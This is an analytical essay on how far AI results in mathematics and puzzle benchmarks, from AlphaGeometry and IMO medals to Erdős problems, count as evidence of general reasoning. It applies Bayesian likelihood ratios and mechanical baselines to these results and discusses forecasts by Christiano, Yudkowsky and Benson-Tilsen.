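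The same model is also good evidence of breadth, because no program that runs a fixed method for one subject could both prove a research conjecture and finish a video game. A high score on a single test is weaker evidence, even if the test is meant to measure general ability. Faisal reported that Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored lower in the standard set-up, although the two may not have faced the same games. Teams can prepare their systems for these puzzles, so a winning entry may not be able to do anything else. GPT-6 Astra is much more likely to manage an unfamiliar task in another field.

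Chen and colleagues can accept all of these results, because their definition requires only "almost all" tasks and people have gaps too. The results are a bigger problem for anyone predicting a model's performance on one particular task, because an average over many tests can hide a gap there. It is safer to test the model on something close to the task, with the memory and tools it will have in use.

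## How much a success should change one's mind

People often can't test a system on the task they care about, so they have to judge it by its score on something else. They can use probability theory to work out how much that score should change their estimate. The theory supports the complaint that a mechanical method weakens the evidence, but only under a condition that critics usually leave out.

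### The argument in numbers

The complaint amounts to this argument:

1. A result supports a hypothesis only as far as the result is likelier if the hypothesis is true than if it is false.
2. If a mechanical method can pass a test, a system without general reasoning is likely to pass it.
3. So a pass is weak evidence of general reasoning.

Premise 1 follows from Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 AI systems have general reasoning, so a system picked at random has a 10% chance of having it. All 1,000 take a test, and 90 of those 100 pass. How much a pass should change the 10% estimate depends on how many of the other 900 also pass.

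| | If 80% of the others pass | If 10% of the others pass |
|---|---|---|
| Systems with general reasoning that pass | 90 | 90 |
| Other systems that pass | 720 | 90 |
| Chance of general reasoning after a pass | 11% | 50% |
| Chance of general reasoning after a failure | 5% | 1% |

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a result is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. For a pass, it is 0.9/0.8 = 1.125 in the first column and 0.9/0.1 = 9 in the second. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 9 by these ratios gives odds of 1 to 8 and 1 to 1, which correspond to the probabilities of 11% and 50% in the table.

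Even in the first column, a failure cuts the estimate roughly in half, so a test that a mechanical method can pass is still useful for ruling systems out.

A program that can prove one theorem by Wu's method can probably prove many others the same way, so after it solves the first few problems in a set of 30, the rest add very little evidence of general reasoning. Treating the solutions as independent would overstate the evidence. If each had a likelihood ratio of 1.125, all 30 together would have a ratio of about 34, enough to raise the probability of general reasoning from 10% to 79%.

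Premise 2 is weaker than it looks, because it depends on who or what takes the test. Wu's method can prove a lot of Olympiad theorems, but a contestant with a pencil and an hour and a half can't run it on most of them. If only 5% of students without much mathematical ability could solve a certain problem by calculation, and 90% of very able students could solve it by any method, a student's success would have a likelihood ratio of 18. The same solution from a computer program might have a ratio close to 1. The existence of a mechanical method matters only if the solver could plausibly be using it or something like it.

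### When the method is known

So far the only evidence is the pass itself. Knowing how the system got there can change the estimate much more.

In the first column, 90 systems with general reasoning and 720 others pass. If the test is a geometry problem, 30 of the 90 might solve it by calculating and 60 by finding an extra point, while 710 of the 720 calculate and ten find the point. The 11% chance of general reasoning after a pass is an average over both methods. A system that passed by calculating has a 30 in 740 chance, or 4%, which is lower than the 10% it had before the test. A system that found the point has a 60 in 70 chance, or 86%.

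Those figures are based on the assumption that systems with general reasoning usually prefer the extra point, but a system that is good at algebra may sensibly choose coordinates. If 80 of the 90 calculated, a pass by calculation would leave the estimate unchanged at 10%.

The calculation also depends on the assumption that a system without general reasoning almost never finds the point. If 300 of those 720 systems found it by trying random points on a fast engine, an extra point in the finished proof would raise the estimate to only 17%. So one needs some idea of how the system searched, as well as what kind of proof it wrote.

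When people can read and understand a program's code, its score may add nothing to what they already know about how general its reasoning is. Anyone who knows how JGEX works knows that it can't do number theory, and no geometry score should change their mind. *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk*, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, gives another example. Someone who didn't know how search engines work might be amazed that a computer can produce a first-rate poem after a few keystrokes, when the computer only looked up a poem that a person had written.

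### Counting only the margin

Nobody has 1,000 systems with known abilities, so the percentages are guesses. A rougher rule avoids most of the guessing by counting a success only as far as it exceeds the mechanical baseline, which is the best score on the test by any method known to lack general reasoning. If such a method already solves a problem using no more time and computing power than the system could use, success on that problem is likely with or without general reasoning, and the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

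How much a success should change one's mind can depend heavily on the baseline. In January 2024, AlphaGeometry had solved 25 problems, while the best program without a trained model had solved 18. Adding Wu's method to AlphaGeometry's engine raised that baseline to 21 later that year, and adding random points to the diagrams closed the gap in December 2025.

Apart from one faulty proof, AlphaGeometry's result has not changed, but people have learned more about other ways of getting it. It was reasonable to be impressed in January 2024, because the alternatives that Trinh and colleagues had tried did much worse. The evidence from the two years since then should make the score less impressive.

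Subtracting one method's total from another's can give the wrong margin, because the two may solve different problems. AlphaGeometry solved four more problems in total than a baseline combining Wu's method with other mechanical methods, but it solved six that the baseline didn't, so six is the better measure of what it achieved beyond the baseline. A safer approach is to check each problem and exclude any that a mechanical method has solved.

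The right baseline also depends on the hypothesis. Placing points at random solved most of the problems in IMO-AG-30, which shows that those problems don't require general reasoning, whatever engine was used. But a test of whether AlphaGeometry's language model had learned where to put points has to account for the engine, because the random version ran on a much faster one.

Invented numbers can show the effect on this second question. Suppose that in January 2024 someone gave even odds that the model had learned this, with a 90% chance of a score around 25 if it had and a 5% chance if it hadn't. The score would have raised their estimate from 50% to 95%. After seeing the random points, they might raise the 5% to 50%, but no higher because of the faster engine. Their estimate would then fall to 64%, still above the original 50%, and other tests of trained models could raise it again.

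The right mechanical baseline depends on how much computation the solver can do. An average gold medallist scores 25.9 on IMO-AG-30, which is now below the mechanical baseline, but a gold medal is still evidence of a student's ability. The machine's score is the wrong baseline for a student, who can't run thousands of attempts on a 64-core machine. For a general-purpose model without tools, the right baseline is probably somewhere between the student's and the machine's. Such a model can write out pages of algebra in text, as Huang and Yang's experiments showed, but it can't do as much algebra as JGEX.

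A large margin over the known baseline may also mean only that nobody has looked very hard for a better mechanical method. Trying random points is about the simplest method there is, yet almost two years passed before anyone published a competitive score with it. So the margin is best read as an upper limit on how much a result can show.

### Algebraicness

Unlike most problems, geometry has mechanical methods that people have studied for decades. Elsewhere there is usually no mechanical baseline to compare against, so a sceptic has to judge how mechanical the work looks. Benson-Tilsen, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, calls this property "algebraicness".

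A problem is "algebraic", roughly, to the extent that people find it hard because they have to work through combinations of things somebody has already defined. It need not involve equations. The rest of the work is coming up with new concepts to think with and build on. Benson-Tilsen asks how much conceptual progress a given problem requires before the rest is "just algebraic". He expects AI to do very impressive things with the algebraic parts.

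By this standard, the 2013 problem about X, Y and H is highly algebraic for anyone who knows about coordinates. It would have been much less algebraic before Fermat and Descartes. How algebraic a problem is therefore depends on which concepts the solver starts with, and a program that runs Wu's method has the most important one, coordinates, built in.

The distinction goes back at least to *Structure, creativity, and novelty* (tsvibt, 2022), an earlier essay Benson-Tilsen wrote under his username. He argued that the reason to want artificial general intelligence (AGI) at all is to understand things nobody has understood yet. He admitted this might be wrong, since solving some huge combinatorial problem, comparable to playing Go well, could conceivably be enough for what people need.

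In a later exchange, another commenter offered him Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve as evidence of progress towards AGI. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes changes to code, an automatic check scores each version, and the system keeps the best ones and changes them again. It found ways to multiply matrices with fewer multiplications and to pack hexagons into a larger hexagon. It also sped up some of the code that trains Google's models, which cut their total training time by about 1%.

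Benson-Tilsen asked whether any of these improvements had come from something other than "chewing through bits of algebraicness", and the commenter didn't think so. Benson-Tilsen replied that he would expect many gains wherever there was algebraicness to chew through, and that they were little evidence about whether AGI was coming. He considered opening up a new area to this kind of work "a very fuzzy signal", and thought a system that came up with mathematical concepts by itself would be a fairly strong one.

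Benson-Tilsen makes a likelihood-ratio argument without numbers, and thinks systems without general intelligence are quite likely to make algebraic gains and very unlikely to invent concepts. The first claim seems right for AlphaEvolve. Its automatic check can discard thousands of bad proposals, so the model doesn't need to understand why the good ones work. But it isn't quite fair to call the whole process mechanical, because the model's proposals have to be better than random changes for the search to make progress in a reasonable time. The natural baseline is the same loop with random changes to the code instead of the model's proposals.

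The second half requires explaining what it means to come up with a concept by oneself. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a debate with the researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen says a person has an idea in an "originary" way if it starts with them and isn't copied from somewhere, even if other people have had it before. He says small children mostly work out for themselves what a chair is, and only then learn the word for it. He thinks language models don't learn like this.

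At least two results count against that claim, because in each the system arrived at something that wasn't in its examples. The small network that Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113 learned to represent the numbers as angles, although its training data contained only sums. Demski mentions an experiment in which researchers trained language models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function, and the models could sometimes write down the function's code.

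Benson-Tilsen could answer that these ideas are tiny, and that the first took an enormous amount of practice. He does list how much data models need among his reasons for doubting that their performance shows "the makings of a strong mind". But that answer would make the difference between models and people a matter of degree, which makes it harder to say how big an idea must be to count.

Others doubt that there is a sharp line between algebraic work and inventing concepts. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's essay argued that creativity is mostly combining concepts, and that clever people have better building blocks and search among them more efficiently. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that there is a continuum between applying a well-known technique and developing a new one, since a new technique is arguably 100 different things put together. If they are right, a system that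 became good enough at the algebraic side would eventually invent concepts, and the "very fuzzy signal" would be evidence of that ability.

### The Erdős problems

Another commenter then pointed out to Benson-Tilsen that AI systems had contributed to solving two open problems, Erdős problems 205 and 1051, and asked whether this had changed his mind. The numbers come from a list of more than a thousand mathematical problems that Paul Erdős posed and other mathematicians collected.

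He answered "very little", and added that the results were hard to evaluate and that he hadn't studied them. Except when speaking loosely, he tries not to talk about whether AI can do mathematical research, because "research" covers too much. Most examples in a broad category are much easier than its hardest ones, so a model that can prove something new and nontrivial may still be unable to think of a concept that mathematicians find interesting. He would be surprised and alarmed if mathematicians began to take lots of concepts directly from models' reasoning and build theories on them.

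He was applying a standard he already had, so his answer is mostly not an excuse, though it looks like one. He had singled out the invention of concepts as the stronger sign before anyone asked him about the Erdős problems. But his answer is weaker because he gave it without looking at the proofs. A proof of an open problem may or may not contain a new idea, and he couldn't tell which just from knowing that the problem was solved.

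A harder case for him is Erdős problem 1196, which GPT-5.4 Pro solved. It concerns primitive sets, which are sets of whole numbers where no member divides another. The prime numbers are one example. Jared Lichtman, who had spent four years proving a related Erdős conjecture about these sets, said the model's proof was from "The Book", Erdős's name for an imaginary volume in which God keeps the most elegant proof of every theorem.

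Mathematicians usually say this about a short argument with an idea that nobody had thought of using there, not about a long search through cases. Lichtman is also very unlikely to underestimate the problem's difficulty. This doesn't show that the model invented a concept, because the idea could be an old one that nobody had tried on this problem. But a system without general reasoning is surely much less likely to produce such a proof than to produce a better packing of hexagons.

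### Everything looks mechanical afterwards

The main objection to the argument is that people can use it to dismiss any success by a machine. Whenever a machine solves a problem, someone can call the solution mechanical, and in one sense they will be right, because a computer produced it by carrying out instructions.

Logic strengthens the objection. A computer can check a formal proof line by line, so it can also find one by listing every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checking each in turn. This mechanical method will eventually find a proof of any theorem that has one. If the existence of a method made a success worthless as evidence, no proof by a machine could count.

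In a conversation with Epoch AI, Litt said that the best way to judge how hard a problem was may be to look at the structure of the proof afterwards, but that this is "a little dangerous" when the solver is a model, because it leads people to change their standard after the model has met it. They see the model's proof and say, "Well, that wasn't that hard. I just pressed a button." Litt also put the open problems that AI had solved by then at about the level of an easy or medium Olympiad problem. That may well have been accurate, since nobody had spent much time on some of them, but it was also the kind of judgement he was warning about.

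Moving the goalposts after a system succeeds lets a sceptic discount successes while counting failures in full. Suppose that before a test a sceptic gives a system a 10% chance of having general reasoning, and says that only 10% of systems without it would pass. By the table above, a pass should raise the sceptic's estimate to 50%. But when the system passes, the sceptic decides that the test was easy to pass mechanically, raises the pass rate for systems without general reasoning to 80%, and ends up at 11%. If the system had failed, the sceptic would have kept the original figures and gone down to 1%.

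By those original figures, the system had an 18% chance of passing, so the sceptic's estimate after the test would average 0.18 × 11% + 0.82 × 1.2%, or about 3%. This violates Bayes' theorem, under which the average of the possible estimates after a test must equal the estimate before it. Honest updating gives 0.18 × 50% + 0.82 × 1.2% = 10%, which matches the sceptic's starting estimate. Someone who expects a test to lower their estimate on average should have lowered it already.

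A recent example is the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns maps that use polynomials to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. One such map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the map that sends (u, v) to (u − v², v) undoes it. A map's Jacobian determinant at a point measures how much the map enlarges small regions nearby. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

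An AI model found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* calls it remarkably simple and suggests that the hard part was finding a good way through an enormous number of possible maps. That makes it easy to say that the model "only" searched. Checking a counterexample is also routine, because one just calculates the determinant and shows that the map sends two different points to the same place.

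Anyone could have suggested the mechanical method of listing polynomial maps and testing them decades ago. Computers have been able to do this for most of the conjecture's history, but listing maps blindly had not produced a counterexample. Dismissing the success as mechanical therefore requires a much more specific method, one that narrows down the possible maps enough to find the right one with a realistic amount of computation.

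Litt gave Epoch AI an older example of the same difficulty. Euler conjectured that, for instance, a fifth power can't be the sum of only four other fifth powers. A computer search in the 1960s found that it can:

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

The similar question for fourth powers was too big for a direct search. Noam Elkies settled it in 1988 by restating it in a form that a computer of the time could handle. Litt thinks naive brute force would probably still fail today. The computer did the searching in both cases, but few mathematicians would say that Elkies only searched. What the Jacobian result shows about the model likewise depends on who or what narrowed the search. When Monash Lens published its account, the details of the prompt and the model's output weren't public.

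### Naming the method in advance

Before a system takes a test, sceptics who think a mechanical method could pass it should say which method, how much computing time it needs and roughly what it will score. They could then no longer dismiss a success by pointing out that a program could have found the proof by listing all possible proofs. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 symbols, so no realistic computing budget would get anywhere near a proof of that length.

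A sceptic who says beforehand that 80% of systems without general reasoning would pass a test has good reason to change their mind only slightly when a system passes. But they have also predicted that such systems will usually pass, so if simple programs keep failing, the sceptic was wrong about how easily a mechanical method can pass the test.

It would be best to run a mechanical method as well as name it. People had done both with Wu's method in geometry long before AlphaGeometry existed, so AlphaGeometry deserved no credit towards general reasoning for the problems that Wu's method could already solve. It was fair to be surprised by the other problems it solved.

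Applying the rule strictly would be a mistake, though, because it would exclude the random points, which nobody had proposed by January 2024. Duan and colleagues backed their claim that the problems were easy with a program that solved most of them. A working method is good evidence about a test even if it comes late, as long as its designers didn't fit it to the answers. Choosing points at random leaves little room for such fitting, since it uses no knowledge of the individual problems. Hand-written rules are easier to fit to the answers, and the best check is to finalize them before trying them on the next year's Olympiad.

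So what deserves suspicion is a mechanical method that someone describes only after a success and never runs.

### Where this breaks down

Naming methods in advance is easiest when the set of problems is fixed. Naming the achievement that would show general reasoning is much harder, and Benson-Tilsen has good reasons for disliking requests to do so. In the discussion of his essay, someone asked whether he would be impressed if a language model solved a problem by introducing a new definition that people found useful. He answered that he could write a short script to print definitions from a template, each describing topological spaces in which every subset with one property also has another. (Topology studies shapes and spaces without regard to distance.) With 100 properties, the script would print 9,900 definitions that pair two different properties, and a few might well be new and useful.

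A task that seems to require creativity can turn out to be "surprisingly easy to do without creativity". If he had named this task as his test and somebody had run such a script, he would have had to accept a silly result or take back the test. If he took it back, people would accuse him of moving the goalposts, even though he would be right that the script wasn't creative.

Tasks that can be specified precisely also tend to have answers that are easy to check, and developers can train models on such tasks. Benson-Tilsen argues that the results of 2024 models look more impressive than they should because the models were trained on short, clear and measurable tasks. Asking for a precise test in advance therefore pushes people towards the tests on which success is the weakest evidence of general reasoning.

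Some of his own suggestions failed when he tried to make them precise. One was to remove everything about angular momentum from a model's training data, teach the model the concept with a few examples, and see whether it could use it. He later called the experiment confused. Physicists had worked on angular momentum long before anyone wrote down the vector product that textbooks now use to define it, so it isn't clear whether the vector product would have to be removed too. A concept is usually tied to many others, and the task can become easy or impossible depending on how many of them the tester removes.

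Even a single theorem can be hard to classify. Another participant proposed giving a system the axioms of set theory and no human mathematics, and asking it to prove Cantor's theorem, which is that no set can be matched one to one with the collection of all its subsets. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose each member x of a set is paired with a subset f(x), and let D be the set of all members x that don't belong to f(x). If every subset were paired with a member, D would be f(d) for some member d. Then d would belong to D exactly when it didn't, which is impossible.

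D was a great idea, but its definition is so short that a program trying short formulas might find it by chance. Benson-Tilsen was much less confident that a system would fail at this than at rebuilding a large part of mathematics, because the theorem might have "a surprisingly small non-algebraic part". His caution was sensible in advance, but it also means he couldn't tell how mechanical one of the most famous proofs in mathematics is.

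He has also raised his expectations of AI. He now considers it plausible that models will form concepts to some partial or impoverished degree, though large numbers of concepts as interesting and useful as those people produce would still surprise him. He said this before seeing such concepts, so he isn't changing his standard after a success. But each such hedge leaves fewer results that could change his mind, and "as interesting and useful" is a matter of taste.

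His own answer is that people shouldn't always have to supply a test. Courts decide what somebody intended, and all of us decide what is worth doing, without criteria precise enough to bet on. He thinks he should be able to say "you can tell that these AIs don't understand stuff" and have a conversation about it. This is reasonable as a description of how he forms his opinion, but it doesn't help anyone else tell a good judge of understanding from somebody who has made up their mind. In court, the other side's lawyers help to do that.

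One partial remedy is to keep the judges from knowing who succeeded. Experts could rate how mechanical a set of open problems looks before any system tries them. They could also read finished proofs by people and by models, all rewritten in the same style, and rate how much of a new idea each contains. Rating the same proof lower when they believed a machine had written it would show the bias Litt described. If they consistently found few ideas in the models' proofs without knowing whose they were, the sceptics would have a much better case than they can make by looking at each success afterwards.

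## Forecasts drawn from narrow successes

Chess was the usual test of machine intelligence before Olympiad problems, and several researchers published forecasts of what a champion program would show. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, so those forecasts can be checked.

### Chess

In *Chess-Playing Programs and the Problem of Complexity* (1958), Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached "the core of human intellectual endeavor". They acknowledged that there might be a trick that was to human thinking what the wheel is to the leg, but they saw no sign of one. Such a trick would be very effective and perhaps very simple, but wouldn't help explain how people think. In another paper that year, Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer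 would discover and prove an important new theorem.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), Douglas Hofstadter speculated that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. He thought such a program might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and wanted to talk about poetry.

Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½. It examined about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had tuned with the help of grandmasters. It could not play draughts or do anything else outside chess.

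A rough calculation shows why that was enough. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so the two sides can play their next six moves each in about 3 × 10¹⁸ ways. A standard rule lets a program skip any line of play that can't affect its choice, which in the best case leaves about 4 billion final positions to examine. Deep Blue could examine that many in about 20 seconds.

A mechanical method for playing chess well did exist after all. Newell, Shaw and Simon had a good excuse for missing it, because one of the programs they described, by Alex Bernstein, examined about 2,800 positions in eight minutes, or six a second. Deep Blue was more than 30 million times as fast. A mechanical method can perform very poorly at one computing speed and be unbeatable at another, so a forecast that runs for decades has to allow for faster computers.

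In 1996, after Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov, Hofstadter told the New York Times that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He had changed his mind about chess but not about machines. He could point to a specific method that somebody had built and run to justify the change, even though it looks like moving the goalposts.

Simon and Newell's other prediction suggests how little one could infer from the chess result about anything else. They had expected a computer to become chess champion and one to prove an important theorem in the same decade. In 1996, a purpose-built prover settled the Robbins conjecture, an algebra question from 1933, but no run of important theorems followed. In May 2026, 29 years after Deep Blue's win, AI autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a subfield of mathematics for the first time, according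 to OpenAI (2026).

### The Olympiad forecasts of 2022

The AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky made much more careful forecasts about the International Mathematical Olympiad. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) gave an 8% chance that an AI would win a gold medal at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, while Yudkowsky put the chance above 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of those years.

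He had to say in advance which problem was the hardest. He chose Problem 6, or Problem 3 if Problem 6 was geometry or if Problem 6 was algebra and Problem 3 was combinatorics. He avoided geometry because he expected that people could solve most Olympiad geometry problems "without any kind of AI" if they tried hard enough, including those that take a person some insight.

Even so, the rule did not exclude every problem that software could solve mechanically. A commenter pointed out that Problem 3 of 2005 was an inequality in three variables, which software could prove in one line by writing an expression as a sum of squares. The simplest case of this method is a² + b² ≥ 2ab, which is true because a² + b² − 2ab = (a − b)², and no square is negative. Christiano agreed. He thought there might be a 10% chance that one of the four hardest problems would be such an inequality, and a 50% chance that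 a serious effort would then solve it. Together these give 5%, more than the 4% he had given to all routes combined. He kept the forecast anyway, and said it was fair to mark him down if an AI succeeded that way.

Another commenter had sat on the jury of the Romanian Master of Mathematics, which is reputed to be harder than the Olympiad. This juror thought Christiano had set the chance of gold much too close to the chance of solving the hardest problem. Olympiad juries accept problems that can be solved by a calculation if it would take a good contestant more than a few hours, but a program can do such a calculation. In a typical year with two geometry problems, a geometry solver would therefore start with 14 points. An easy combinatorics problem would bring it to 21, and one medium problem in algebra or number theory to 28, which is sometimes enough for gold.

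The 2015 contest would have suited a dedicated AI even better. Its five easiest problems were two geometry problems that could be solved by calculation, an easy combinatorics problem, an equation in whole numbers and an equation whose unknown is a function. The juror thought a dedicated AI might have earned 35 of the contest's 42 points on these while being nowhere near able to solve the sixth problem. The juror wrote that the two probabilities could be close only if the bet was restricted to general problem-solving models.

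The juror was broadly right about geometry. As the comment also said, the main difficulty was turning the text into algebra, and the programs that later did well on IMO-AG-30 mostly relied on people for this. In 2024 another commenter cited the score of 27 out of 30 for AlphaGeometry with Wu's method as a sign that Yudkowsky was on track to win. But Christiano had tried to exclude this kind of success from his harder forecast.

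Christiano also said beforehand that if an AI won gold, his probability of transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%. His probability of a "hard takeoff", a sudden jump in AI's abilities, might rise from 30% to 50%. The first change moves the odds from 1:3 to 2:3, a likelihood ratio of 2, and the second has a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. These are modest updates for an event he thought had only an 8% chance.

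If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would also get one "bit" of credit as a forecaster, because he had given that outcome twice the probability that Christiano had. If no AI won gold, Christiano would get about an eighth of a bit, since his 92% for that outcome was only slightly higher than Yudkowsky's 84%. A reader objected that nobody should trust Yudkowsky twice as much because of one bet that neither man had spent much time on. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable to hardly update on that question.

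He would shift his view in the same direction, but less, if an AI won gold in some years without solving the hardest problems. He would not shift it at all for a silver or bronze medal.

### The scores from 2024 to 2026

| Year | Entrant | Score out of 42 | Gold cutoff | Hardest problem, by Christiano's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof with AlphaGeometry2 (specialised) | 28 | 29 | Not solved |
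| 2025 | Google's Deep Think and OpenAI's experimental model (general-purpose) | 35 | 35 | Not solved |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 (language model) | 42 | 29 | Solved |
| 2026 | Nvidia's Nemotron system (language models, two of them trained further on Olympiad-style proofs) | 30 | 29 | Not solved |

In 2024 Google DeepMind's specialised programs solved four problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, taking two to three days where contestants get nine hours. AlphaGeometry2 solved the geometry problem, and AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, solved three others, including Problem 6, which almost no contestant solved. But AlphaProof failed on Problem 3, which was the hardest that year by Christiano's rule because it was a combinatorics problem and Problem 6 was algebra.

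Problem 6 gives a property of a function and asks for a proof that the function has another property. People solve it by proving general facts about the function, such as that it never takes the same value twice. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, AlphaProof instead solved it by applying the given property over and over, in a long, tedious analysis of cases. None of the seven solutions in the contest's marking guide looked like AlphaProof's.

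In 2025 two general-purpose models solved five problems with ordinary written proofs, just enough for gold. The prediction market on the question resolved to yes with Christiano's agreement. The models failed on Problem 6, the hardest by his rule, so of the two forecast events, only the 8% one happened. By his own conditions, this result called for the smaller update.

AI systems first got full marks in July 2026. GMA News' *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest* reports that Huawei and Xiaohongshu each announced a score of 42 out of 42, which only seven of the 666 human contestants achieved. Deedy Das, an investor, informally tested four other leading models on the same questions and said that they all got full marks too.

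*An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's entry, a system that wrote hundreds of proofs for each problem, criticised them and rewrote the best. It got full marks on four problems and one point each on Problems 3 and 6. The official graders gave it 30 points, while its own verifier and a separate panel of models each gave it about 32. The whole difference came from Problems 3 and 6, where the models gave more credit to proofs that the human graders thought nearly worthless. By 2026, then, the systems with gold medals included one that could solve every problem in the exam and Nvidia's, which couldn't solve the two hardest or reliably detect its failures.

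### Did the 2025 gold medal teach anything?

Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that there was very little to learn from AI models' results at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. It based this on Evan Chen's difficulty ratings, in which 5 is easy for the Olympiad and 50 is "brutal". The models solved the five problems rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and failed the one rated 50. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 has had at least five problems rated 25 or lower.

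A contest like that can't measure much. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the American olympiad, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 in 2024. Publicly available models were also close. In tests by MathArena, a group that evaluates models on mathematics contests, and counting the best of four tries, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the problem rated 20 or 25 that others struggled with and got substantial partial credit on other problems.

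It solved one problem, the one rated 25, which was the hardest that any model solved that year, and it got partial credit on the two rated 15.

Epoch AI also read the proofs and found little in them that existing models hadn't already shown. Problem 3, for example, is about functions f for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all positive whole numbers a and b. Like people, the models tried prime numbers for a and b, an obvious choice that soon gives most of the answer.

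One good reply to this is Epoch AI's own forecast. Before the contest, Epoch AI gave only a 5% chance that a language model would solve Problem 3 or Problem 6 or produce a really creative solution, and wrote that solving either problem would mean at least a leap forward in writing proofs. Both models then solved Problem 3. Calling the result uninformative afterwards looks like the change of standard that Litt warned about.

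That charge is only partly fair. Epoch AI had also written beforehand that medals are a fickle measure and that the particular problems would matter. Problem 3 was also unusually easy for its position, according to Chen, a coach who rated its difficulty for people. The mistake in the forecast was using a problem's position as a stand-in for its difficulty. A forecast about "a problem that Chen rates 35 or higher" would have avoided the argument.

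A better reply, which Epoch AI concedes, is that the models were reliable. Each model could submit only one solution per problem, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps. A computer can't automatically check a proof in ordinary language, although people agree quite well on what makes one valid. A model that meets this standard five times out of five may be able to meet similar standards in other work that is hard to check. AlphaProof's score a year earlier was no evidence of this, because AlphaProof could use Lean to check whether each proof was right.

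The speed of the change was also informative. No model did well at first on the American olympiad in March 2025. Four months later, two models solved five Olympiad problems. Epoch AI is right that models were already close to being able to solve these problems, but that mostly means the surprising progress happened a few months earlier.

### What the medals predicted

Specialised programs were still competitive in 2025. Epoch AI notes that one such program, which the company Harmonic built to write formal proofs as AlphaProof does, solved the same five problems as the general-purpose models. No one could have used the scores alone to tell the two kinds of system apart, or to predict which would matter more a year later.

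Moshkov and colleagues describe a progression from systems built around formal checking in 2024, to general-purpose models that wrote ordinary proofs in 2025, to research agents such as Google's Aletheia. Aletheia uses Deep Think, a version of which won gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, to write, check and revise proofs of research-level results.

The unit distance problem is the best-documented case. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs. A square grid gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours at distance 1 and each pair involves two points. Shrinking the grid so that a distance of 5 becomes 1 gives about 6n, because most points in a large grid then have 12 such neighbours, since 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². Some other distances give even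 more pairs, but the total never grows much faster than n, and for nearly 80 years most mathematicians thought that no arrangement could do much better.

OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had found arrangements with at least n^(1+δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero and infinitely many values of n. The mathematician Will Sawin showed that δ can be 0.014. The gain is tiny for any figure one could draw, since n^0.014 doesn't reach 2 until n is about 3 × 10²¹, but it is enough to refute Erdős's conjecture.

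The proof is algebraic. One can treat the grid point (a, b) as the number a + bi, where i² = −1, so that a² + b² factorises as (a + bi)(a − bi). How many neighbours a point has therefore depends on how certain numbers factorise. The model replaced these numbers with ones from more complicated number systems that have more symmetry. But the proof isn't mechanical in the way Wu's method is. Wu's method can't express the question, because the number of points isn't fixed, and no known procedure leads from the question to those number systems. Number theorists knew the tools well, but the connection to distances in the plane surprised them.

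OpenAI describes the model as general-purpose and says it was neither specially trained for mathematics nor set up for this problem. The problem came from a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI gave the model, so people still chose the question. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt said this was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

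Another case, from November 2026, concerns minimum spanning trees. Suppose a company knows the cost of every possible cable between pairs of towns and wants the cheapest network that connects them all. An old mechanical method always finds it by going through the cables from cheapest to most expensive and keeping each one that doesn't close a loop. The open question was how fast such a method could be. Computer scientists wanted one whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of possible cables. They had one that does this using random choices, and another without random choices that was slower by a tiny factor.

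Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed the gap. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (GPT-6.2 Astra) and that their own work was to verify, simplify and clarify. The problem had been open for decades, and Aaronson's wife, Dana, had spent about two years on it. GPT-6.2 Astra, a general-purpose model, also scored 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games.

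Here a machine invented a new method that experts had sought for decades. That is a different achievement from running a procedure that a person invented, as a machine did with Wu's method.

Some papers give models less credit. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), a paper on finding shortest routes through a network, acknowledges GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra only for help with some proofs and with drafting. How much of a joint result is attributed to the model now often depends on an acknowledgment like this one.

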